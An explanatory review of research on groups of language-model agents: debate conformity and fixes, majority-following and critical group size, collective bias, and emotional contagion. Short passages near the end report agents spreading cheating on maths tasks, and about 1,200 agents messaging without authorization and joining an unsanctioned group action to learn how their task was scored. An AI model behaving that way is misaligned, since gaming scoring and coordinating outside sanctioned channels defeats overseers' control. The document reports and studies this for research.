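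DEAR, which Wu and colleagues introduced in August 2026, learns what to filter. After each round, software measures how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are. One small neural network uses these similarities to select which peers each agent reads next. A second network sets how random each agent's next answer will be. The researchers trained both networks by rewarding correct final answers and left the language models unchanged.

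With three Qwen3-8B agents, DEAR averaged 72.3% on four sets of maths problems, compared with 65.3% for ordinary debate and 65.2% for a vote. On four sets of other questions, it averaged 73.7%, compared with 65.5% for ordinary debate and 68.2% for a vote. It also used about a third as many tokens as ordinary debate.

Wu and colleagues measured harmful conformity as the share of agents in a correct minority who switched to the majority's wrong answer, and useful correction as the share of agents in a wrong minority who switched to the majority's correct answer. The table gives both as percentages for MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The networks had not trained on either test.

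| Method | Harmful conformity, MATH-500 | Useful correction, MATH-500 | Harmful conformity, TruthfulQA | Useful correction, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 51.4 | 73.9 | 41.7 | 79.3 |
| DMAD (varied perspectives) | 70.8 | 66.4 | 26.7 | 45.5 |
| CortexDebate (filters by confidence) | 23.3 | 59.6 | 20.8 | 68.3 |
| MAD-M² (filters by how predictable the text is) | 70.9 | 69.7 | 31.0 | 78.9 |
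| DEAR | 18.3 | 82.5 | 18.3 | 86.7 |

CortexDebate cut harmful conformity by at least half on both TruthfulQA and MATH-500, but it also blocked useful corrections, which is the usual trade-off. DMAD blocked even more useful corrections on TruthfulQA, and on MATH-500 it increased harmful conformity and reduced useful corrections. DEAR was the only method that reduced harmful conformity and increased useful corrections on both tests.

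That result is impressive and a little puzzling, because the networks use only the similarity of the answers, not the soundness of the arguments. Part of the gain may come from controlling randomness, since accuracy fell when the network that does this was removed. The networks also need training questions with known answers, and they work less well on types of questions they weren't trained on. With GPT-4o-mini, networks trained on maths reached 76.0% on TruthfulQA, compared with 83.5% for networks trained on general questions and 72.0% for ordinary debate.

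### Overruling the majority

The last remedy changes how the votes are counted, not the debate itself. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answer 1,754 questions independently and then debate for two rounds. The final vote split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenting agent was right on 175 of them (25.5%).

The researchers attribute these cases to errors that the models share. The figure is weak evidence of that, because independent agents would also produce many such cases. If three independent agents were each right 70% of the time on two-option questions, the lone agent would be right in 30% of two-to-one splits.

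Minority Sentinel is a classifier that estimates the chance that a lone dissenting agent is right and overrules the majority if that chance exceeds a threshold. It uses 22 features of the debate, such as how often agents changed their minds, whose reasoning others endorsed, and how GPT-4o scored each side's arguments. It overruled the majority correctly 39 times and wrongly 9 times, which raised accuracy by 1.71 points, from 74.3% to about 76%. When GPT-4o read the debates and made the decision instead, it overruled the majority correctly 70 times and wrongly 94 times, so accuracy fell by 1.37 points.

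This method acts only after the agents have finished debating, so it doesn't block useful corrections during the debate, but it did overrule nine majorities that were right. The true gain is probably smaller than 1.71 points, because He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each set of questions using the same predictions they then scored. With one threshold for all the questions, the best gain was 1.08 points. Both gains are relative to a vote taken after the debate, so they don't show that debating and then overruling some majorities is better than counting the agents' first answers.

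## What happens when hundreds of agents follow the majority?

Large groups of agents can all settle on the same arbitrary choice without being told to agree. They can also stay on an option they would have rejected if the group had started evenly split. The debates and discussions covered so far involved at most 20 agents. To study larger groups, researchers have mostly reduced the task to a choice between two options, which lets them use mathematics that physicists developed for magnets.

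### Choosing between two letters

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2026), in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, all released in 2023 or 2024. Half of the agents in a group started with the letter k and half with z. Each run then repeated three steps:

1. Software picks one agent at random.
2. The agent reads a list of all the other agents, with a random name and the current letter for each, and replies with the letter it wants to support.
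3. That reply becomes the agent's new letter.

The agents got no reward for agreeing. They also had no memory, and the list left out their own current letter, so nothing tied an agent to its earlier choice. The researchers kept swapping the two letters at random, because models tend to prefer some labels to others. (The preference for "Yes" over "No" was too strong for swapping to remove.)

In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agents reached full agreement in every run, within about ten turns per agent. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku agents never did. The study's preprint, *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (2025), also describes an experiment that started with 150 Llama 3 70B agents and divided any group that failed to agree by letter. The groups kept splitting until they were small enough to agree, and one group of 25 did so quickly.

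### The majority force

One number, the lead m of the first option, describes the state of a group:

m = (agents choosing the first option − agents choosing the second) / all agents

If 70 agents out of 100 choose k, then m = 0.4. An even split gives 0, and full agreement gives 1 or −1. For nine of the ten models, the chance that an agent picks the first option approximately followed the formula

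P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β is the majority force, which measures how strongly the agent follows the larger side. If β is 0, the agent is equally likely to pick either option. With the 70–30 split, it picks the leading option 65% of the time when β is 0.8, 77% when it is 1.5 and 92% when it is 3. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception, since it sometimes went against small majorities.

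These percentages suggest how the group will change. If 70% of the group holds an option, its lead shrinks when each agent picks it only 65% of the time and grows when each agent picks it 77% of the time.

To find where the lead stops changing, count a choice of the first option as +1 and a choice of the second as −1. The old choice of a randomly picked agent averages m. Its new choice averages

P(m) − [1 − P(m)] = 2P(m) − 1 = tanh(βm).

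For a positive m, the lead therefore grows when tanh(βm) is above m and shrinks when it is below. It settles where

m = tanh(βm).

With β = 0.8, the only solution is m = 0. A lead of 0.5 produces new choices that average 0.38, a lead of 0.38 produces choices that average 0.29, and so on until the group returns to an even split.

With β = 1.5, an even split still solves the equation, but it is unstable. A chance lead of 0.1 produces choices that average 0.15, so the lead grows. A lead of 0.95 produces choices that average 0.89, so it shrinks. The lead settles at about 0.86, with 93% of the agents choosing the same option, which can be either of the two.

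The change happens at β = 1, because tanh(βm) almost equals βm when the lead is small. The same equation describes the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of all the others.

### The critical group size

A majority force above 1 can produce a large majority, but full agreement takes more. Even when all the others agree, an agent strays to the other option with a probability of 1/(1 + e^(2β)). That is about 5% when β is 1.5, so a group of 100 will nearly always contain a few dissenters. To have fewer than about one dissenter at a time, a group of N agents needs a majority force above roughly

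β = ½ ln N.

This threshold is 1.7 for 30 agents, 2.2 for 80 and 3.5 for 1,000. The time a group needs to agree grows only with the logarithm of its size above the threshold but exponentially below it, where in practice a large group never agrees.

In most of the models, the majority force also weakened as groups grew. De Marzo and colleagues define the critical group size as the size at which the falling majority force meets the rising threshold. They put it at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the majority force was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried.

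The critical size grew roughly exponentially with a model's score on the MMLU exam. The researchers compare it with Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many relationships a person can maintain, usually put at 150 to 250. The comparison is loose, because maintaining a relationship has little in common with reading a list of letters. The estimates of critical size also depend on the prompt. For Llama 3 70B, two of five wordings gave a very different curve, which the formula fit poorly.

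Some accounts, including Garcia's slides, *Network structures and collective behavior of AI agents*, place the critical size where the majority force falls to 1. That is a weaker requirement, because a group whose majority force is between 1 and ½ ln N still forms a majority, but not a unanimous one.

### Why the majority force weakens in long lists

In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) repeated the measurement on six models and argued that the critical size is a limit on perception. Longer lists made narrow majorities harder for the models to follow but did not weaken their response to a clear majority of 75% to 25%. When Itkin added the number of agents on each side to the prompt, GPT-4o's majority force stopped falling as the list grew.

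The table compares the two sets of estimates. Itkin used the β = 1 threshold, so his figures should be higher.

| Model | Limit for full agreement (De Marzo and colleagues) | Limit for any majority (Itkin) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (Itkin used Llama 3.3) | about 30 | about 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | about 1,600 |
| DeepSeek-chat | not tested | none |
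| GLM-5.2 | not tested | none |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | not tested | none |

Even when a model's limit is listed as "None", large groups may not fully agree. DeepSeek-chat's majority force stayed at about 1.9 however long the list was, which is enough for a majority to form. By the stricter threshold, though, full agreement should become difficult above about 45 agents. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even narrow majorities almost perfectly. Itkin warns that his method overestimates the majority force in small groups, so the distinction between models with and without a limit is more reliable than the exact limits.

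De Marzo and colleagues rejected the explanation that models fail to follow a majority because they can't count it. They asked the models for the most frequent letter in lists where each letter had between 40% and 60% of the places. With lists of 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4o 76%. Yet GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow a majority in groups as small as 20.

Itkin's own check suggests the same. When he asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, its performance did not fall as the group grew. He reads this as support for the perception account, but a model that can find the majority when asked has not lost the ability to perceive it. The results would make sense if models can find a narrow majority when asked to, but do so less reliably when asked which option they want to support. The tally would then help by doing a step the model would otherwise have skipped.

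Neither study shows that the agents respond to the list as a group of peers. They may be responding to repetition, since a list of letters is very repetitive and Hu and Qu found that repeated lines can sway a model even when they aren't attributed to a speaker.

### When conformity competes with a preference

Models usually have a preference when the options mean something. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave nine models 100 pairs of positions, mostly political, such as globalism and nationalism, with a few like cats and dogs. They described each model's replies with an extra term:

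P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The number h measures the model's own leaning toward one of the two options. It equals the lead the other option needs in the group before the agent is equally likely to pick either. If h is 0.2, this happens when 60% of the group supports the option the agent likes less.

Suppose that β = 2 and h = 0.2. In an evenly split group, an agent picks its preferred option 69% of the time, and the group moves to that option. But the settling condition, m = tanh[2(m + 0.2)], also has a stable solution at a lead of about −0.87. If more than about 72% of the agents start with the option they like less, the group settles with 94% of them on it, because agents that might have returned to their preference conform to the large majority. With β = 2, a leaning h above 0.27 is strong enough to prevent this.

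The clearest example in the study came from groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split always moved to self-identification. When 45 of the 50 agents started with biological sex classification, nearly all groups stayed with it. With smaller initial majorities, the outcome varied from run to run. On "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the model's leaning was strong enough that every group moved to renewable energy.

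The researchers used the fitted values of β and h to calculate that Gemma 3 27B groups could get trapped on more than 60% of the pairs, compared with about 60% for a small version of Gemini 2.5 and about 30% for GPT-5 Mini. They then tested 20 pairs for each model, starting with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. The calculation correctly predicted which pairs groups would stay trapped on and which they would recover on.

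Conformity preserved these positions only after something else, here the experimenters, had put most of the group on the disfavoured side. In the study, "misalignment" means only a departure from the model's own leaning, so if that leaning was bad, conformity could hold a group in a better position. The researchers inferred each leaning from replies to lists of other agents' opinions, not from agents answering alone, so the study does not directly show that the agents would reject these positions on their own.

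### Larger groups can be more predictable

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied groups in which no agent sees everyone's choices. Agents meet in random pairs, and each names one of two words. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. An agent's input describes only its last five meetings.

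To simulate thousands of agents without calling a model for every choice, the researchers first recorded how likely the model was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible histories. They then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities. They did this for four models and 11 pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive.

Groups distorted the preferences of their members in three ways:

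- **Amplification.** A slight individual preference became a strong group preference.
- **Creation.** GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups favoured "African".
- **Reversal.** Individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o groups settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. A few early matches can lead a small group to settle on either word, but these chance effects average out in a large group, so a small but consistent asymmetry in the model's replies decides the result. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Large Llama groups did not settle on either word in two of the pairs.

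An earlier study by three of the same researchers, *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), shows where such an asymmetry can come from. Llama-3.1-70B agents chose between the letters Q and M, and had no significant preference in their first meeting. An agent that played M against a partner's Q in its first meeting, and Q against a partner's M in its second, chose M in its third 85% of the time. After the same history with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing single agents without a history would not have revealed this difference.

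As groups grow, they seem to find it harder to agree when agents read a full list, but they agree more predictably when agents meet in pairs. A likely reason is that the list gets longer with every added agent, while a record of five meetings stays the same length. The incentives also differ. Flint and colleagues gave agents points for matching, so an agent that copied its last partner may have been trying to score rather than simply following others.

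### Committed minorities

A few agents that never change their choice can sometimes overturn the one a group has settled on. Ashery and colleagues started with groups that all used one word and added agents that always used the other. The share needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% for Llama-3-70B, about one agent in a group of 48, to 67%, a majority, for Llama-2-70b. Words that the model favoured were harder to displace. Llama-3.1-70B groups abandoned their less favoured word even without added agents.

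In people, a laboratory experiment with a similar game found a tipping point of about 25%, and theoretical models suggest 10–40%. The tipping point for agents varies so widely that a single figure is meaningless without specifying the language model and the words used. The 2% result also came from agents that remembered three meetings instead of the usual five, which may have made them easier to convert.

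The effect can outlast the minority. In the opinion-pair experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, adding 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 Gemma agents moved the group to "biological sex classification", and it stayed there after the stubborn agents had gone. On energy, the group returned to renewables even after facing 225 stubborn opponents. Individual agents remembered nothing in either case, but past choices still influenced them through the group's current choices, which each agent read before replying.

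For some pairs, fewer than one stubborn agent for every ten ordinary ones was enough. De Marzo and colleagues add that an agent responds to the opinions it sees, not to the group's actual make-up. A small minority that posts very often could therefore have as much influence as a much larger one.

### From bare choices to real work

These experiments leave out most of what agents do at work. The choices have no correct answer, the agents give no reasons, and in the main experiments every agent in a group runs on the same model. An agent loses nothing by following the majority when the options are k and z, but when one option was clearly wrong, as in Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's sentences, frontier models mostly ignored their peers. The agents in these experiments also see a complete list of everyone's views, while an agent on a forum such as Moltbook reads only a handful of messages.

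The closest real cases are probably decisions where several options would do and consistency matters, such as naming a variable or choosing a file format. ScienceAlert gives the example of coding agents that keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in the code. De Marzo told the site that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks. Some evidence suggests that the effects persist in a slightly richer setting. When Flint and colleagues let agents add short justifications, groups still developed biases that strengthened with size.

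A Google DeepMind experiment is closer to real work. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), 100 agents were solving mathematical problems when some learned to cheat. Cheating then spread suddenly through the group, while other agents tried to counter it. This is hard to describe with a single majority force, because cheating can spread as a useful trick even if agents ignore how many others are cheating, and because some agents opposed it.

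The same difficulty arises outside the laboratory. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without authorization and about 700 had joined an unsanctioned group action. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the most common reason in the agents' reasoning was to learn how their task was scored. This suggests a shared aim more than a wish to go along with the others. The messages still had informational influence, because agents acted on what they learned from them. But we can't tell from transcripts alone how many agents would have done the same without the messages, and stated reasons can leave out the influence of peers, as Qwen2-72B's explanations in BenchForm nearly always did.

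## Does emotional tone pass from one text to the next in controlled tests?

Emotional text can make a model's next reply more emotional, but the effect varies widely between models, and most tests can't separate a text's tone from its content. The clearest results come from tests in which a model rereads its own words. Evidence that one agent's tone changes another's comes mainly from a simulation in which agents play people and from conversations between copies of the same model.

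### A model reading its own frustration

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks and rejected every answer. One task was to make 156 from the numbers 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150 along the way. The researchers had made the puzzle impossible but said in the prompt that a solution existed. In the longest test, they rejected the model's answers seven times, each time with a curt but unemotional reply such as "Still incorrect."

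Claude Sonnet 4 then found the most negative passage in each reply and scored it from 0 to 10. A remark like "this is crazy, i give up" scored 3 or 4, and scores of 5 or more counted as high frustration. Repeated attempts did not count as frustration unless the model used openly emotional language. GPT-5-mini rescored 260 of the replies, and 78% of its scores were within one point of the originals.

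Gemma-3-27B's mean frustration score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and some of its replies deteriorated into capital letters, apologies and crying emojis. Over 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached high frustration, compared with less than 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

Soligo and colleagues then varied what the model could read before each new attempt at the puzzles:

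| What the model read | Mean frustration | High-frustration replies |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections and its own earlier replies | 1.5 rising to 5.5 | about 80% by turn five |
| Neutral prompts ("Continue", "Okay") and its own earlier replies | about 1.7 throughout | almost none |
| Rejections, with its own earlier replies hidden | 1.7 rising to 3.4 | about 14% by turn five |
| Rejections and its earlier replies, quoted in one user message | 5.7 by turn eight | 77% by turn eight |

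The neutral prompts show that being stuck for several turns was not enough to cause the rise. The user's messages were unemotional, so the model can't have copied its frustration from them. Hiding the earlier replies removed most of the high-frustration responses, so the model's own words seem to have amplified its reaction. But those replies also contained failed attempts, so hiding them removed more than the frustrated language.

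Another of the paper's tests comes closer to isolating tone. The researchers took extremely frustrated replies, cut off the last 200 tokens, paraphrased the rest and had models continue from there. One model was a version of Gemma they had trained to stay calm. Its replies in the ordinary tests were almost never highly frustrated, despite repeated failures, but 38% of its continuations were. This suggests that a model that rarely produces frustrated text can still continue in that tone once a reply has begun that way. However, the frustrated text was presented as the start of the model's own reply, and the researchers did not test whether a peer's frustrated message would have the same effect.

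### Training a model to stay calm

Gemma's tendency to express frustration seems to come largely from its later training. When Soligo and colleagues had the base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo continue the same partly written replies, all three showed similar levels of frustration. Training to follow instructions then raised the level in Gemma and lowered it in the other two.

Prompts telling Gemma that it was naturally calm, and that proving a puzzle impossible also counted as success, cut its mean frustration score in three-turn conversations from 4.3 to 2. However, 10.5% of its replies still showed high frustration. Training it to imitate calm replies did not help.

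Direct preference optimization worked much better. Training on only 280 pairs, each containing a frustrated reply and a preferred calm one, reduced the share of high-frustration replies from 35% to 0.3%. The pairs were all about number puzzles, but the improvement extended to other questions, and scores on maths, reasoning and emotional-understanding tests did not fall.

Such training could teach a model to hide frustration while still representing it internally. Soligo and colleagues found that signs of frustration also weakened in Gemma's middle layers, which suggests that the model was not just hiding it. They tried the method on only one model and warn that a more capable one might learn to hide its frustration.

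### Emotional text and later decisions

Emotional text can also change how a model describes itself. *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025) found that traumatic narratives raised the anxiety GPT-4 reported. Mindfulness exercises then lowered it, though not to its original level. GPT-4 may only have been giving answers that fit the narratives, so this doesn't show that its behaviour would change.

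In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026), Ho, Zhu and colleagues tested behaviour with the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a draw but lose money overall because of heavy penalties. The other two pay $50 a draw and make a profit overall. Before playing, the model wrote a short scene meant to evoke an emotion such as anger without naming it, and the scene stayed in its input throughout the game.

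On average, the emotions did not significantly change how well the agents learned to choose the profitable decks, but with 18 runs per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Anger made agents running on Qwen2.5-7B that read a plain list of past results settle on a deck about 11 rounds earlier (Cohen's d = −1.29), while agents of the same design running on GPT-oss-20b settled later (d = 0.85). Both effects were large compared with the ordinary variation between runs, but neither change reliably affected the quality of later choices.

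Other results are similarly mixed. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) reports that adding a fixed emotional sentence to a question usually changes average accuracy only slightly. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) induced emotions by directly altering small models' activations. This affected the models' choices in strategic games, but often in unstable ways that did not match what people would expect.

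These experiments show that emotional text can affect a model's decision. Emotional contagion would also require the model to express the emotion in a way that another agent could pick up.

### Alarm in a simulated crowd

Durupinar (2026), in *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, built a simulation in which this can happen. Between 10 and 26 agents move through a virtual space such as a concert or an evacuation. Each has a mood made up of two numbers between −1 and 1. Valence says how pleasant the mood is, and arousal says how activated the agent is. About every three and a half seconds, each agent goes through a loop:

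1. **Perceive.** Software describes in words what the agent can see and hear, such as nearby people's faces, gestures, movements and screams.
2. **Appraise.** The language model reads this description along with the agent's personality, goal, current mood and recent memories. It replies with a target mood.
3. **Express.** In the same reply, the model chooses the agent's face, gesture, voice and movement, which other agents can then perceive.

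The agent's mood moves only part of the way to the target:

a(t + Δt) = (1 − λ) · a(t) + λ · a_target

Here a is valence or arousal, and λ sets how far it moves in one step. Durupinar used λ = 0.5, so each step covers half the distance.

For example, suppose an agent starts with a valence and arousal of 0, then sees people who look alarmed. In a separate test of single appraisals, the main model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gave a highly neurotic agent in this situation a target valence of −0.60 and a target arousal of 0.80. After one step, the agent's valence is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−0.60) = −0.30, and its arousal is 0.40. Durupinar counts an agent as panicked if its valence is below 0 and its arousal is above 0.35, so this agent is already panicked. An emotionally stable agent got targets of −0.20 and 0.37. Its arousal is 0.185 after one step and, if the target stays the same, takes five steps to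 pass 0.35.

No rule in the simulation copies one agent's mood to another. The language model sets a target mood, and the formula only smooths the change toward it.

### How far the alarm spread

The best evidence of contagion comes from a test by Durupinar in which 26 agents stood in a long, narrow lane with no stated reason for alarm. Durupinar made four agents at one end panic. Agents further away tended to panic later, as if alarm were travelling at about one metre per second, though it often faded before reaching the far end. Within 12 metres of the source, 97% of agents panicked at some point, compared with 15% in the most distant group.

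Durupinar then repeated the experiment with the agents unable to perceive one another's expressions. The share of appraisals in which agents were panicked fell from 60% to 9%, so most of the panic depended on what the others expressed. The share was 48% when agents could perceive only voices and 16% when they could perceive only faces. Voices reached more agents because they carried in every direction. The agents' reasoning suggests that the kind of expression also mattered, since they treated a fearful face as someone's private feeling but a protective gesture as a sign of real danger. Much of this contagion is therefore informational influence.

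In an evacuation that began with one panicked agent, the average share of alarmed agents rose to 47% within 20 seconds, then fell as the crowd reached safety. It levelled off at 22%, although individual runs ended anywhere between 0% and 76%. A standard epidemic model, in which people who recover can catch the disease again, also predicts a plateau:

alarmed share = 1 − γ/β

Here β is the rate at which alarm spreads and γ is the rate at which agents calm down. A plateau of 22% means β is about 1.28 times γ. The model fits the plateau better than the early peak, probably because its rates are fixed while the agents' surroundings became safer.

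The evacuation scenario is weaker evidence of contagion than the lane scenario, because an evacuation is alarming in itself. In a shorter version of the evacuation, agents with alarmed neighbours tended to be more alarmed at their next appraisal. That link disappeared when Durupinar compared agents only within the same run and controlled for a general trend over time.

Calm agents had only a weak effect. Durupinar replaced two or four members of an evacuating crowd with calm, organized agents who called out reassurance almost constantly. With four calm agents, the share of appraisals in which the other agents were panicked fell from 77% to 69%, and the share with visible signs of alarm fell from 46% to 31%. Durupinar suggests that the model gives more weight to signs of alarm than to reassuring ones.

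### The role of the prompted personalities

With GPT-4o-mini instead of Gemini, alarm did not spread along the lane in any of 20 runs. The four agents meant to start the panic showed signs of alarm in only 3% of their appraisals, compared with 98% under Gemini. The other agents had almost nothing to react to, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-4o-mini agents would resist a peer's alarm. In the single-appraisal test, GPT-4o-mini did respond negatively to an alarming scene, but the agent's personality made little difference.

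When the agents ran on Gemini, their emotions depended largely on their personalities. In an evacuation that began with no panicked agent, agents were panicked in 30% of appraisals when the crowd's average neuroticism was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in 92% when it was 0.9. Personality also affected which emotion spread. In a crowd waiting at a narrow gate with four angry provocateurs, disagreeable agents showed anger in 54% of appraisals, while agents with average personalities showed it in 14% and mostly reacted with fear.

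This limits what the simulation shows about ordinary agents. The instructions tell the model to "role-play one person in a moving crowd" and to react as that person would. A model that has learned that neurotic people are easily frightened will make a neurotic character panic, as a novelist would. Agents that write code or post on a forum usually have neither a neuroticism score nor software that stores their mood and feeds it back to them.

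When Durupinar removed the personality from the single-appraisal prompt, Gemini still gave a strongly negative target mood in response to alarmed neighbours. However, the prompt still told it to play a person in a crowd and report a mood. Durupinar acknowledges that some influence between agents was inevitable in this design, and treats the pattern of its spread as the main finding.

### Simulated replies on a Reddit-like network

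Qiang (2025), in *Emotion Diffusion in Real and Simulated Social Graphs*, studied written replies, which are closer to what agents on a forum exchange. One simulated user posted a neutral message, and a language model instructed to stay neutral wrote 31 replies. A sentiment classifier labeled 26 positive and 5 neutral. In the next round, almost every reply was positive.

The positive tone of the replies can't have come from the original message, which was neutral. Models often write politely and helpfully, and a sentiment classifier may count that as positive emotion. If the original message had been cheerful, the same replies would have looked like contagion. A test of contagion therefore has to compare replies to emotional messages with replies to neutral ones, including when the data come from real forums.

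Qiang also had the model DeepSeek-Chat write 100 chains of replies, each involving four users, and compared them with more than 13,000 replies from a Reddit forum about world news. The simulated chains mostly kept the tone of their first message, while the tone on Reddit often changed as people argued or answered sarcastically.

This seems to conflict with the neutral message that drew positive replies, but the tone may have persisted because the prompts for the chains told the model which emotion to work with. The simulated users also never met again, while people on Reddit kept returning to the same discussions. The comparison shows that these chains imitated Reddit poorly, but it can't show how agents with their own goals and histories would reply to one another.

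### Two copies of Claude

Positive emotion can build up when two copies of a model talk freely. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic described connecting two instances with open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom." In 90–100% of conversations, the instances soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and began using spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, and many included Sanskrit, strings of emojis or near-empty messages representing silence.

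Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations tend to move towards from different starting points. It counted words in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, an average of about 96 times per conversation, and "love" appeared in 95%. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic said it had not deliberately trained the model to do this.

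When the instances could end the conversation, they ended it after about seven turns on average. By then they had usually discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude, but had not reached the spiritual stage. The extreme endings therefore depended partly on the experimenters keeping the conversation going, which required the models to keep writing even when they had nothing to add.

A plausible explanation is a feedback loop, which Jake Eaton suggested when he interviewed two Anthropic researchers for *Claude Finds God*. Each instance reads a warm message and replies a little more warmly, which gives the other a warmer message to answer. The loop resembles Gemma's, except that another copy of the model writes half of the text.

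But the experiment had no condition in which one speaker stayed neutral, so it can't separate contagion from the model's own tendency to drift in long conversations. Claude Opus 4 also reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where it had a specific task or role. Some of those tasks were harmful, and in one example the other party was an auditor trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. The model can therefore drift without a copy that returns its enthusiasm, though the much higher rate in free conversations suggests that a copy, an open-ended prompt or both make drift more likely.

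### Later models

Newer Claude models do not all drift toward the same topic. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a page of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, summarizes a repeat of the experiment with 200 conversations per model. Consciousness was the most common main topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Claude Opus 4 (about 35%). Claude Opus 4.6 most often discussed whether it was merely performing (about 46%), and Claude Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself (about 50%). The 35% for Claude Opus 4 is compatible with the earlier 90–100%, since consciousness can come up in a conversation without being its main topic.

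Section 7 of the same notes lists uncertainty as the most common topic for Claude Mythos Preview, at 50%. In 55% of its conversations, the two instances ended up stuck in coherent but circular talk about the conversation itself, a calmer ending than bliss or a stream of emojis.

Claude and some other recent models still drift towards bliss. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (November 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge to sort conversations between copies of several recent models into six phases, the last two being spiritual convergence and a reduction to symbols. Conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached those last two phases before the halfway point and stayed in them. The phases came from earlier descriptions of the bliss state, which may have encouraged the judge to find it.

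The same study also compared the wording of the messages. The two speakers in a conversation changed in similar ways, as we would expect from contagion. But conversations with different random starts also ended in similar places when they involved the same model, so much of the direction seems to come from the model itself. Two copies of a model would therefore probably drift together even if neither influenced the other's tone. Pairing models that drift in different directions would be a better test, because contagion should then move each one away from its usual ending.

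## Do moods spread through reply chains on an agent forum?

On Moltbook, negative messages get more negative replies than other messages do, but most of their replies are still neutral or positive. If each reply depends only on its parent (the message it answers), the effect is almost gone after two replies. The data can't show how much of the effect is contagion, since a reply is usually about the same subject as its parent.

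### Negative posts and their replies

*Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) compares the tone of each comment on Moltbook with that of its parent, the post or comment it answers. The archive it uses runs from 27 January to 6 May 2026 and holds 2,894,804 posts by 177,496 agents and 1,479,965 comments by 20,309 agents.

They labeled each message negative, neutral or positive with a classifier built for tweets. They chose it after testing four classifiers on 300 Moltbook messages they had labeled by hand. It was right 84% of the time, and the others were right 39–62% of the time. Random mistakes would make the link between parent and reply look weaker than it is. But if the classifier mislabeled, say, security jargon as negative, it would do so in both the parent and the reply, which would make the link look stronger.

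Negative posts made up 8% of all posts but drew 24% of the comments. They averaged 1.54 comments each, compared with 0.43 for neutral posts and 0.38 for positive ones. The neutral posts probably include many of the forum's token-trading commands, which give agents little to discuss, but that doesn't explain why positive posts drew even fewer comments. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) similarly reports that adversarial posts, such as attempts to manipulate other agents, received six times the engagement of normal content.

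A post can attract attention without passing on its tone. The table shows, in percent, how the tone of replies varied with the tone of the parent post.

| Parent | Negative replies | Neutral replies | Positive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 29.7 | 53.4 | 17.0 |
| Neutral | 17.4 | 55.6 | 27.0 |
| Positive | 11.3 | 43.6 | 45.1 |
| All comments | 19.6 | 53.8 | 26.6 |

Ben Chaabane and colleagues conclude that agents neutralize negativity, emphasizing that neutral replies to negative parents were far more common than negative ones. This is true in the sense that 70% of the replies did not continue the negative tone, but neutral replies were no more common after negative parents than in general. When the researchers shuffled the replies' labels at random, 53.7% of the replies to negative parents were neutral, almost the same as the real figure.

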